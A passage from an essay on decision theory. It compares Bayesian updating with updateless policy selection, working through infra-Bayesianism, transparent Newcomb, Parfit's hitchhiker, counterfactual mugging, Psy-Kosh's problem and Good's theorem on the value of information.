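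V(accept) − V(decline) = P(A) × k − P(B) × c.

So accepting the cost is worth it exactly when P(A)k is greater than P(B)c. With the barns, 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the best policy is to help. If the neighbour were a poorer judge, and would help with probability 0.7 if you would help and 0.2 if you wouldn't, the gain k would fall to 10 and the best policy would be to refuse. Updating would then give the right answer even though the problem isn't separable, so the two conditions are sufficient for updating to be optimal but not necessary.

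An agent that updates on seeing the neighbour's barn in flames assigns probability zero to A and one to B. It therefore refuses for any positive c, no matter how large k is. In counterfactual mugging, which the next section describes, A and B are the two sides of a fair coin, so the threshold reduces to k > c.

### Three meanings of "ignoring the evidence"

The claim that the best policy can require "ignoring the evidence" may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

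An agent can update on evidence and still act the same way whatever it sees. With the utilities in the pneumonia case, treating is better than observing only if the probability of sepsis is above about 0.355. If a positive test result raised that probability from 0.30 to only 0.35, a doctor who updated correctly would observe the patient after either result.

An updateless agent instead chooses its policy by weighing outcomes with its prior, then uses its observation to look up the action that policy prescribes. Its behaviour can still vary with its observations as much as any other agent's. The updateless doctor treats after a positive test and observes after a negative one, and the updateless barn owner has to see whose barn is burning. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailed agent that reasons this way. It refuses because the demand has arrived and the best policy prescribes refusing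 when that happens. They grant that it may seem strange for an agent not to condition on what it has observed.

Finally, an agent may decline to acquire the evidence at all. Someone who expects to give in after reading a blackmailer's letter might do better to leave the post unopened. An updater can have good reason to avoid information in this way, as a later section explains. An updateless agent has less need to, because its policy can already prescribe for each letter whatever it would have done without reading it. (The exception is when others react to the act of looking, and not just to what the agent does afterwards.)

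### The imitation argument

Soares and Fallenstein accept that updating usually gives the best policy, but they argue that selecting policies is never worse and is sometimes better. An agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations. An agent that conditions cannot always act as if it were selecting policies. In symbols, let π_U be the policy that results from updating after every observation. Since π_U is one of the policies available to the selector,

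max_π V(π) ≥ V(π_U).

The shop and the barns are cases where the selector does strictly better.

The inequality is hard to dispute as mathematics, but it assumes that the world responds only to what the agent would do, not to how the agent decides. If someone rewarded agents for the act of updating, a selector could copy the updater's every action and still miss the reward. The main difficulty is interpreting V, which is an average weighted by the prior, because an agent that has updated on its observation no longer holds that prior. The barn case illustrates this.

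| What happens | Prior probability | Helper's expected utility minus refuser's |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's barn burns | 0.05 | +14 |
| The neighbour's barn burns | 0.20 | −3 |
| Neither burns | 0.75 | 0 |

The prior average favours the helper by 0.1. But an agent watching its neighbour's barn burn knows which row it is in, and in that row the helper is 3 units worse off. The average that favours helpers includes cases that the agent knows are not its own. The imitation argument shows that a selector is better by the standards of someone who hasn't yet looked, but without a further premise it doesn't give the agent at the fire a reason to help.

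Defenders of policy selection have offered several such premises. Soares and Fallenstein consider someone building an agent that may later meet a blackmailer. The builder has seen nothing yet, so the prior is the right measure, and even CDT recommends building an agent that refuses. This is convincing advice for builders, but Schwarz already grants it, and it doesn't answer the objection about an agent that is being blackmailed. One could also appeal to the long run. Over a thousand such years, a helper would pay 3 about two hundred times and gain 14 about fifty times, for a net gain of about 100. But if the neighbours remember who helped, an updater would help too, to protect its reputation. Barnett argues that refusing to condition becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as the farmer with the harvest did. That is a good reason to want to be such an agent, but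 Schwarz can grant this too.

A better reply is to ask what justifies updating. If the standard justification for Bayesian updating is dynamic consistency, then it too relies on judging the agent's later preferences by the agent's earlier ones. Someone who holds that the earlier standpoint has no authority once the evidence is in must therefore defend updating on other grounds. This means that updating needs an argument as much as policy selection does, though it doesn't establish that the agent at the fire should help.

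The selector's advantage also depends on how accurate its prior is. If the agent's barn had only a 0.01 chance of burning, being a helper would be worth 0.01 × 14 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.46, but an agent with the prior given above would still help. A selector can plan to respond to evidence about fire risks, but it chooses that plan using the probabilities its prior assigns to that evidence.

### Updating without discarding the other branches

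Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a way for an agent to condition on an observation and still agree with the plan it made earlier. The method is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly because it is too complicated. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to them. The agent values a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

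For an agent like this, updating can conflict with the best plan even if nothing in the world responds to the policy. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and the agent is in one of two worlds but has no idea how likely each is. After tails it receives 0 in world 1 and 10 in world 2. After heads it must choose between a bold action, which pays 6 in world 1 and 2 in world 2, and a steady action, which pays 3 in both. Before the toss, the bold policy has an expected payoff of 3 in world 1 and 6 in world 2, so its worst case is 3. The steady policy has expected payoffs of 1.5 and 6.5, so its worst case is 1.5. The agent therefore plans to be bold. But if it sees heads and conditions on that in each world, the worst case is 2 for the bold action and 3 for the steady one, so it switches to steady.

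The sum no longer splits by observation because the agent takes the minimum over the whole of it. What happens after tails helps to decide which world is the worst one, and ordinary conditioning throws that information away. The infra-Bayesian update keeps it. For each distribution in the set, the agent stores a pair consisting of a measure, which need not sum to one, and a number called the offset. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

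(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale factor, b the offset, g the utility function, and L equals 1 on the branch that the agent has observed and 0 elsewhere. The measure shrinks to the observed branch, and the expected utility of the excluded branches goes into the offset.

After heads, world 1 has weight 0.5 and offset 0, and world 2 has weight 0.5 and offset 0.5 × 10 = 5. Being bold is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0 = 3 in world 1 and 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6 in world 2. Being steady is worth 1.5 in world 1 and 6.5 in world 2. These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent still prefers being bold. (The full rule also rescales the results, which doesn't change their order.) If there is a single distribution and the world doesn't respond to the policy, the offset adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice and the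 rule reduces to Bayesian updating.

To calculate the offset, the agent must know what it would have done on the other branches. Suppose it also has a choice after tails, between a sure 1 and the gamble that pays 0 or 10. The worst-case values of the four policies are as follows.

| | Gamble after tails | Sure 1 after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bold after heads | 3 | 1.5 |
| Steady after heads | 1.5 | 2 |

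An agent that has seen heads should be bold if it would have gambled after tails, and steady if it would have taken the sure 1. It can't tell which without knowing its own policy for a situation that did not arise. Kosoy and Appel's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* therefore makes the agent's behaviour on the other branches an input to the update. The post proves that, with that behaviour held fixed, the agent ranks its possible continuations the same way before and after the observation. This doesn't ensure that the policy as a whole is the best one. In the table, being steady after heads and taking the sure 1 after tails are each the best response to the other, so an agent could settle for 2 when 3 was available. The post also concedes that real agents don't know their whole policy on other branches, and presents the requirement as part of a theoretical ideal.

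The same calculation works when the world responds to the policy, because the weight and the offset can both vary with the action. When the neighbour's barn burns, helping is worth 0.2 × (−3) on the observed branch plus an offset of 0.05 × 0.9 × 20, or 0.3 in total. Refusing is worth 0 plus 0.05 × 0.2 × 20, or 0.2. The agent conditions on the fire and helps, but only because it counts the offset, which an ordinary updater discards. An agent that counts the offset has given up consequentialism, so the result does not vindicate following the evidence in the ordinary sense. Someone who doubts that unrealised branches matter will see no more reason to count the offset than to follow the prior.

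The theory is less successful with some predictors. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models a perfect predictor by letting the agent consider every prediction that might have been made about it. If the agent's action contradicts a prediction, that case counts as impossible and can't be the worst case. This gives the ex ante optimal policy in Newcomb's problem and several others, but it fails when a false prediction would prevent the agent from contradicting it. For example, a borrower who would repay can imagine a lender who wrongly expects a default and makes no loan. The borrower never gets the chance to contradict this prediction by repaying, so the worst case includes the mistake. For the same reason, the method departs from the optimal policy in one transparent version of Newcomb's problem. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a small probability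 of predictor error removes the difficulty there, since the agent then has some chance of proving a false prediction wrong.

### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses actions and receives rewards. They tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward then changes with p at a rate of 20α − 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently followed the optimal policy.

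This tells us little about the update rule. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, had nothing to learn, and did not revise its beliefs during the test. It picked the candidate policy with the highest calculated value. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an EDT agent would one-box too, but say that it would do so for the wrong reason. Their experiment can't distinguish one-boxing for the right reason from one-boxing for the wrong one. Because Newcomb's problem is separable, the experiment can't distinguish updating from policy selection either. The barns, or any other problem with a loss under one observation and a gain under another, would have made a more informative test.

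The agent did update in the other experiments, although the worlds there did not depend on its policy. In one, it chose repeatedly between two levers, one paying out with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better lever could also produce a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and guarded against the worst case, while Bayesian agents started with a specific probability. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, with a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1% had a rate of 65%.

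When only 1% of worlds were risky, protection against a bad prior made the infra-Bayesian agent perform much worse than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

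## Four problems in which the best policy ignores what the agent sees

Four thought experiments have shaped the debate over policy selection. In each, an agent can update its probabilities correctly and still follow a policy with a lower ex ante value than another available policy. Under the best policy, the agent still uses the observation to look up an action, but not to weigh outcomes.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

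In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher published in 2006, the agent can see into both boxes. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Otherwise it leaves box B empty. The agent may see box B full or empty, so a policy must specify an action for each case. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor is 99% accurate, which gives the four deterministic policies these values.

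| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

The top value, for example, is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000.

An updating agent that sees a full box B compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. If it sees an empty box, it also takes both, since $1,000 is better than nothing. Updating therefore leads to the policy worth $11,000, which is $979,010 less than the best policy. CDT and EDT agents behave the same way here, because once an EDT agent has seen what is in box B, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents.

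The problem isn't separable, because the policy affects what the agent sees. Being willing to leave the $1,000 raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99. The other condition for separability holds, since once box B is full, the payoff depends only on what the agent does then. Leaving the $1,000 would be part of the best policy even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy was above about 0.50025.

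An FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the $1,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain its reasoning. The agent uses what it sees to identify which output of its decision function to vary, namely the output for "box B is full", but it doesn't condition on the box being full. When it supposes that this output is "take both", it imagines that the predictor foresaw this and probably left the box empty. So it compares a likely million with a likely thousand, even though it can see the million.

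Nothing the agent does now can make the million vanish, and an agent who takes both boxes after seeing them full gets $1,001,000. But few agents who would take both ever see two full boxes. If equal numbers of leavers and takers play the game, 99% of those who find box B full will be leavers.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described the second problem in 1984. As Barnett quotes it, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver. He offers a large reward for a lift, but he can pay only once he is home. He can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. If he knows he will have no reason to pay once he is safe, he can't sincerely promise to, and the driver leaves him there.

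In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the price is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The only choice comes on reaching the city, so there are two deterministic policies:

pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

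A hitchhiker who updates on having arrived in the city compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Again, the policy affects what the agent observes, because a hitchhiker who would refuse has only a 1% chance of reaching the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in another setting. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes changes the two values to $990,010 and $11,000, the same as in the table above, and adding a constant cannot change which policy is better. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording may be responsible, because one story draws attention to the money and the other to death in the desert. Or people may feel that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved their life. Either way, they conclude that intuitions this sensitive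 to framing deserve little trust.

This caution also applies to the intuition that favours policy selection. If the hitchhiker would feel worse about cheating his rescuer than about losing $1,000, he pays even if he updates, so the case doesn't test policy selection. To test it, we have to imagine a hitchhiker with no gratitude or conscience, and it is less obvious that he should pay.

The outcome also depends on the driver's method, because a lie detector reads what the hitchhiker expects to do, which may differ from what he will do. A man who sincerely but wrongly believes that he will pay gets the lift and keeps the $1,000, so updating is a disadvantage here only for people who know that they update. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that their agents are clever enough to foresee their own behaviour.

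Another of Parfit's cases, which Barnett also discusses, shows what happens when others cannot detect an agent's policy. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. A policy of never giving in would not protect the family by itself, because the robber could not detect it, and the drug makes it visible. Barnett argues that a man who selects policies would still need the drug as a signal, but not to make him keep his side of the bargain, which is to let the robber escape and not note his number plate.

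### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduces Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You must decide whether to pay.

| Policy if asked | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Ex ante value |
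|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who updates on tails sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. *Counterfactual mugging*, a wiki entry on the online rationality forum LessWrong, says that both CDT and EDT refuse. This time the policy has no effect on what the agent sees, because Omega asks for the money whenever the coin lands tails. As with the barns, refusing is a problem because an agent willing to pay $100 on tails receives $10,000 on heads.

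Nesov rules out several reasons you might have for paying. You learn of the arrangement only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, in the sense that it lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so you can't console yourself that other, equally real versions of you are collecting $10,000.

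Choosing among policies instead of acts doesn't settle what to do. Barnett shows this with a version in which the request is for $5 and the prize is $1,000,000. An agent that intervenes on its policy may still keep the coin fixed at tails, and then paying is worth −$5. If it treats the coin as not yet tossed, as Barnett chooses to do, paying is worth $499,997.50.

The answer also depends on what else might have happened. If the coin's bias is unknown, paying is the best policy when the prior probability of heads is above 1/101, or about 1%. Barnett considers a swindler who keeps tossing until tails comes up and then tells the story. Heads could never have led to a payout, so an updateless agent who knows this refuses. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you are sure to meet exactly one of the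 two, and the probability that it is No-mega is p, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 0.33.

An updater who has met Omega can ignore No-mega, but a fully updateless agent must weigh both by the probabilities it assigned before meeting either. It is hard to say why one should have been more probable than the other at that point. Most people would call No-mega far less likely *given that Omega has just turned up*, but that is a posterior judgement, which the updateless agent does not use.

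### Psy-Kosh's problem

The last problem needs no predictor. Psy-Kosh, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, devised it as a simpler version of an earlier puzzle. In that puzzle, an experimenter makes twenty copies of a person, puts either eighteen or two of them in green rooms, and asks those in green rooms whether to accept a bet that affects all twenty. Copies that update on waking in a green room accept the bet, although beforehand they would have wanted to refuse it. The puzzle seemed to be an argument against anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from one's own place among a number of observers. Psy-Kosh's problem is "non-anthropic" because nobody is copied and everyone knows who they are.

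Ten people want as much money as possible to go to a charity. They sit in separate rooms while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. The experimenter randomly picks one of them to be a "decider" if the coin lands heads, and nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether he or she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise, the donations are as follows.

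| Deciders' answer | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 | $700 |

If the ten could talk beforehand, they would agree on nay. Now suppose you are told that you are a decider. This is more likely on tails (0.9) than on heads (0.1), so your probability of tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If all the deciders say yea, the expected donation is now 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is better than $700. But if every decider reasons this way, the charity receives $550 on average instead of $700.

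The 90% is correct. Over many runs, nine out of ten people who hear "you are a decider" are in runs where the coin landed tails. But the coin lands heads in half of all runs, and the only person with a vote in those runs has misleading evidence.

Nobody's policy affects the coin or the choice of deciders, so the policy does not change what anyone observes. But if all ten follow the same policy, what you would say as a decider is also what the others will say when you are not one. Here are the expected donations from your point of view:

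| What you are told | Probability | Policy of yea | Policy of nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a decider | 0.5 | $910 | $700 |
| You are not a decider | 0.5 | $190 | $700 |

A policy of nay costs $210 when you have a vote and gains $510 when you don't. The updating decider considers only the case in which you have a vote, shown in the top row.

The same evidence and update would help an outsider who opens one door at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and answers for the whole group. The outsider should say yea on finding a decider and nay otherwise, for an average donation of 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805. The update helps here because the outsider can give a different answer after the opposite observation, whereas in Psy-Kosh's problem the people who make that observation have no say.

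Updating can give the right answer if each decider counts only a share of the result. When there are nine deciders, each is responsible for a ninth of the donation, so yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This puts nay ahead of yea, in the right ratio. However, the ordinary rule for updating doesn't require dividing the donation, and someone who just wants the charity to have more money has no obvious reason to care about shares.

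Alternatively, a decider can take the others' answers as given. If you expect them to say nay, saying yea leads to either disagreement or $100, with an expected value of $10, so you say nay. If you expect them to say yea, saying nay has an expected value of only $70, so you say yea. The argument for switching from nay to yea therefore requires each decider to suppose that all the others switch too. An EDT agent among people who reason alike will suppose this, but a CDT agent will not, and will stay with nay if the group has agreed on it. The CDT agent would also stay with yea if it expected the others to say yea.

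### Who gets the gain

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits from the better policy. In "all-upside" cases, the agent who acts benefits. In "mixed-upside" cases, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the acting agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy is better depends on the prior.

One can apply the distinction by holding fixed whatever the policy doesn't influence and comparing how much better or worse the best policy does than updating. The predictors in this table are perfect.

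| Problem | What is held fixed | Best policy compared with updating |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | nothing relevant | +$999,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | nothing relevant | +$999,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | coin lands heads | +$10,000 |
| | coin lands tails | −$100 |
| Psy-Kosh's problem | coin lands heads | +$600 |
| | coin lands tails | −$300 |

The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are all-upside. An agent who leaves the $1,000 behind already has a million, and one who pays the driver is alive to do so. The comparison doesn't depend on a prior, and Demski regards choices that stay good however the chances shift as much more objectively good. An opponent can still say that the agent already has the million and would be richer with the extra $1,000. This repeats the earlier objection about the money in plain view, but agents who would act on it do not get the million.

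Counterfactual mugging is the purest mixed-upside case, since the only person who pays is certain to get nothing back. Psy-Kosh's problem is a less extreme case, because deciders who say nay still give heads a probability of 0.1, so they are not making a sacrifice for a branch they have ruled out. But nay is the better answer given a probability of 0.5 for heads, which none of them now holds.

In William MacAskill's "Bomb" case, as in the transparent boxes problem, the agent's policy affects what the agent sees. In one version, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if a predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, forecast that you would take it even on seeing a bomb inside. If the predictor forecast that you would take the right-hand box, the left-hand box contains a bomb that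 will burn you to death if you take it. You see a bomb. Unless burning to death is about a trillion trillion times worse than cleaning up glitter, the best policy is to take the left-hand box even when you see the bomb.

The people who benefit from that policy are the ones who find the left-hand box empty. Anyone who sees the bomb and follows the policy dies painfully and gains nothing. With the transparent boxes, the policy makes good news more likely, so the agent who makes the sacrifice is also enjoying the good news. Here, as in refusing blackmail, the policy makes bad news less likely, and the agent who makes the sacrifice is one of the few it failed to protect.

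Demski notes that a decision theory can deliver the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, and thinks it unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse. An agent might therefore use one method with firm guarantees for the all-upside cases and a messier compromise for the rest. An argument from the hitchhiker also doesn't automatically support paying Omega. Barnett relies on this inference, admitting to having found no compelling argument for paying in the mugging itself and defending the refusal to condition by its success in the hitchhiker problem. But unlike the hitchhiker, who has been rescued by the time they pay, the person who pays Omega has received nothing.

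### The case against paying Omega

You know that the coin landed tails, that no version of you will receive $10,000, and that Omega will not come back, so paying the $100 gets you nothing. As with the barns, the ex ante value of paying includes a branch that you know you are not in. That value can't be a reason to pay unless you already have some reason to care about what would have happened in that branch. Barnett favours paying but accepts that ignoring evidence about one's actual situation looks irrational on its face.

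The objection is stronger when the prize is smaller. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $101 on heads. Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50, so an updateless agent still pays, even after seeing tails, when it is certain to lose $100. If its prior probability for heads had been 0.497 instead of 0.5, paying would have been wrong even by its own standards. Many people who feel some pull towards paying in the original case feel none here, which suggests that the pull comes partly from the size of the prize.

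### Replies, and how far they reach

One reply appeals to advance commitment. Nesov observes that if you had known about the deal before the toss, you could have signed a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused Omega. Any updater would gladly sign, since signing is worth $4,950 and they would never have to pay the penalty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had. Barnett's gym membership showed that this principle needs limits, because a person who forgot to preregister should not act as if they will get the discount. The principle fits the mugging better, because Omega responds to what you would do whether or not you signed anything, while the gym gives the discount only to people who completed the form.

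Still, the commitment argument relies on reasoning from before the coin landed. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asks readers to imagine Omega apologising that it would have given them $10,000 if it had not predicted that they would refuse to pay. The commenter argues that they would then wish they had been the sort of person who pays, so they should be that sort of person now. Another commenter replies that this treats heads and tails as equally likely when the toss is already over. The advice is good for anyone who has not yet met Omega, but it no longer helps someone who has just heard "tails".

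A general resolution covers more cases than a contract. You could resolve today to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to in any situation of this kind. The resolution would cover deals whose details you never foresaw, including a single mugging, as long as you made it before Omega's prediction and before learning how the coin fell, and it held when the time came. But if you had never considered the matter until Omega appeared, commitment would give you no reason to pay.

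Repeated play gives a stronger reason to pay, but it applies to fewer cases. LessWrong Wiki reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who faces the problem repeatedly should pay, since paying now improves its chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round. If Omega bases its next prediction on what you do today, each further round is worth $4,950 to a payer, so a chance of just over 2% of one more round covers the $100. An agent that updates in the ordinary way can make this calculation, so CDT should also recommend paying, according to the wiki. The argument doesn't apply to Nesov's case, which has no next round.

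Repetition may still explain why paying appeals to people. Another commenter on Nesov's post describes a lottery van that stops at your house while you are out. Two $100 tickets remain, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the loser, and asks for his $100 back. Readers tended to say that they would repay him. But as others replied, you will go on living next to Bob, and you want him to do the same next time. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him. Without a neighbour or future favours, the intuition may give little support for paying a stranger who is about to leave for good.

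Someone might also pay because they care about what happens in other branches. Let d be the weight they give to a dollar in the branch that did not happen, compared with a dollar in their own. They should pay if d × $10,000 is more than $100, so any weight above 0.01 is enough. In the $101 version, the weight must be above 0.99. This explains the difference in people's reactions without appealing to updatelessness, since a person who cares a little about the other branch will pay in the original and refuse in the variant.

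Concern of this kind applies fully to the unforeseen case, because it doesn't depend on when you heard of the deal. But it changes what you want, and it gives an agent who wants only money in its own actual future no reason to pay. Suppose the mugging involves two strangers who care nothing for each other. A coin picks one to be asked for $100, and if that person agrees, the other receives $10,000. A selfish stranger has no reason to agree after being picked, however good the arrangement looked to both of them before the toss. Someone who has updated on tails and doesn't care about the other branch is in the same position toward the self who would have seen heads.

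The last reply is that updaters do not want to remain updaters. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* supposes that today you can turn yourself into an agent who will pay in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. By ordinary expected utility you should do so, since the change is worth $4,950. Theorists call an agent reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace itself with a different kind of agent. The updater fails this test, and the commenter concludes that an agent must be fully updateless to be reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that, by a correct decision theory's own standard, agents should use that theory, and they object to CDT because by its standard agents should stop following it.

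The argument does not prove full updatelessness. An updater deciding whether to change itself uses its current probabilities, so it will arrange to pay on coins whose results it hasn't yet learned, but it has no reason to pay on a coin it has already seen land tails. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about CDT agents, which would modify themselves for future problems but act as before in problems already under way. An updater that first hears of Omega when it learns the coin landed tails therefore never wishes it had been changed in time for this mugging, except in the way people wish in hindsight that they had placed a winning bet.

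In the unforeseen case, reflective consistency can still serve as a test of theories rather than a motive for the agent. On this view, a theory is defective if it recommends abandoning itself before a toss, so its advice after the toss carries no authority. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency. They hold that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who pays and also rational, if you never did, to keep the $100. This position is not contradictory, so an opponent needs the further premise that the right way to choose cannot change once the evidence is in, which is very close to what the two sides were already disputing.

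## When it pays not to look

An agent that expects to choose badly after seeing some evidence can sometimes protect itself by not looking. This is odd for a rational agent, which could apparently look and then ignore what it saw. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Avoiding information can therefore help only where one of the proof's assumptions fails.

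### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose an action a and can first observe, at no cost, which of several results o has occurred. Write u(a, o) for the expected utility of a given o. The two ways of proceeding are worth

choose now: max_a Σ_o P(o) u(a, o)

look first: Σ_o P(o) max_a u(a, o)

Let a* be the best action to choose now. After any result, the agent can still choose a*, so the best action given that result is at least as good as a*. Averaging over the results, weighted by P(o), shows that looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now. Looking is worth more if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

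In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can give each US state the tax regime that suits it best will do at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on all fifty. In the pneumonia case, the best action without the test was to observe the patient, which was worth 70.0, and the best policy with the test was worth 85.0. The test was therefore worth 15 units, well above its cost of 3.

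Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, in a neglected 1931 paper, both saw this before Good, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

The proof assumes that the agent will use the evidence as it now wishes, that looking changes only the agent's beliefs, and that the agent weighs the results with a single prior. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a test for whether an agent regards a coming change of belief as learning. The agent passes if its present probability for a claim, given that its later probability will be x, is also x. Ulysses fails this test before he meets the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he thinks they will be dangerous even if it does. So he arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does.

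According to Wheeler, the usual reply to apparent exceptions is that learning has a hidden drawback in these cases, which the agent should weigh like any other. This fairly describes some of the cases below. In others, though, learning does harm only because of what the agent itself will choose to do afterwards, and the agent could avoid that harm if it could commit itself in advance.

### Paying not to know

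Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a variant called Optional Newcomb. Before the agent chooses between one box and two, the experimenters say that they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it sees the contents, whether the opaque box is full or empty. If it does not look, it will take only the opaque box. With the 90% predictor from earlier, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent pays the dollar not to look, and would pay up to almost $799,000. Skyrms uses a similar case, in which the agent turns down a free look, to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. A CDT agent has no reason to pay, because it will take both boxes either way and does not think looking affects what is in them.

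Skyrms also argues that the theorem holds for CDT in general, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a counterexample. An agent must take a black box or a white one and may first check whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would check, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely, so without checking it takes the white box, for an expected $1. If it checks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it takes the black box. But before checking, it values the black box at only $0.50, so a CDT agent prefers not to check. It avoids checking because it would learn that it is someone who checked, as well as learning about the weather, which is irrelevant.

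In both cases the agent wants to avoid the evidence only because it disagrees with its later self about what to do next. Isaacs and Levinstein note that the agent in Optional Newcomb would rather keep its dollar and commit to taking one box whatever it sees. Likewise, an agent that could commit to the white box would lose nothing by looking out of the window.

Ahmed and Salow generalize this into a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. Suppose you can bet on heads or tails, and can also make your bet depend on whether it rains. You then have four options, which include the original two, betting on heads regardless and betting on tails regardless. The best of the four therefore can't be worse than the better of the original two. This argument requires only a consistent ranking of the options,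 not expected utility. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer itself, since it could program a computer to place the bet.

The difference that commitment makes can be put in the notation used earlier, where π_U is the policy that results from updating. If looking has no other effects, then

an agent that can commit gets max_π V(π) by looking,

an agent that cannot commit gets V(π_U) by looking,

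and each gets max_a V(a) by acting without looking. The first quantity is never below the third, because always doing a is itself a policy. But V(π_U) can be below it, and then the agent should refuse to look. An updateless agent is in the same position as one that can commit, so it never has to avoid free evidence for fear of what it will do with it.

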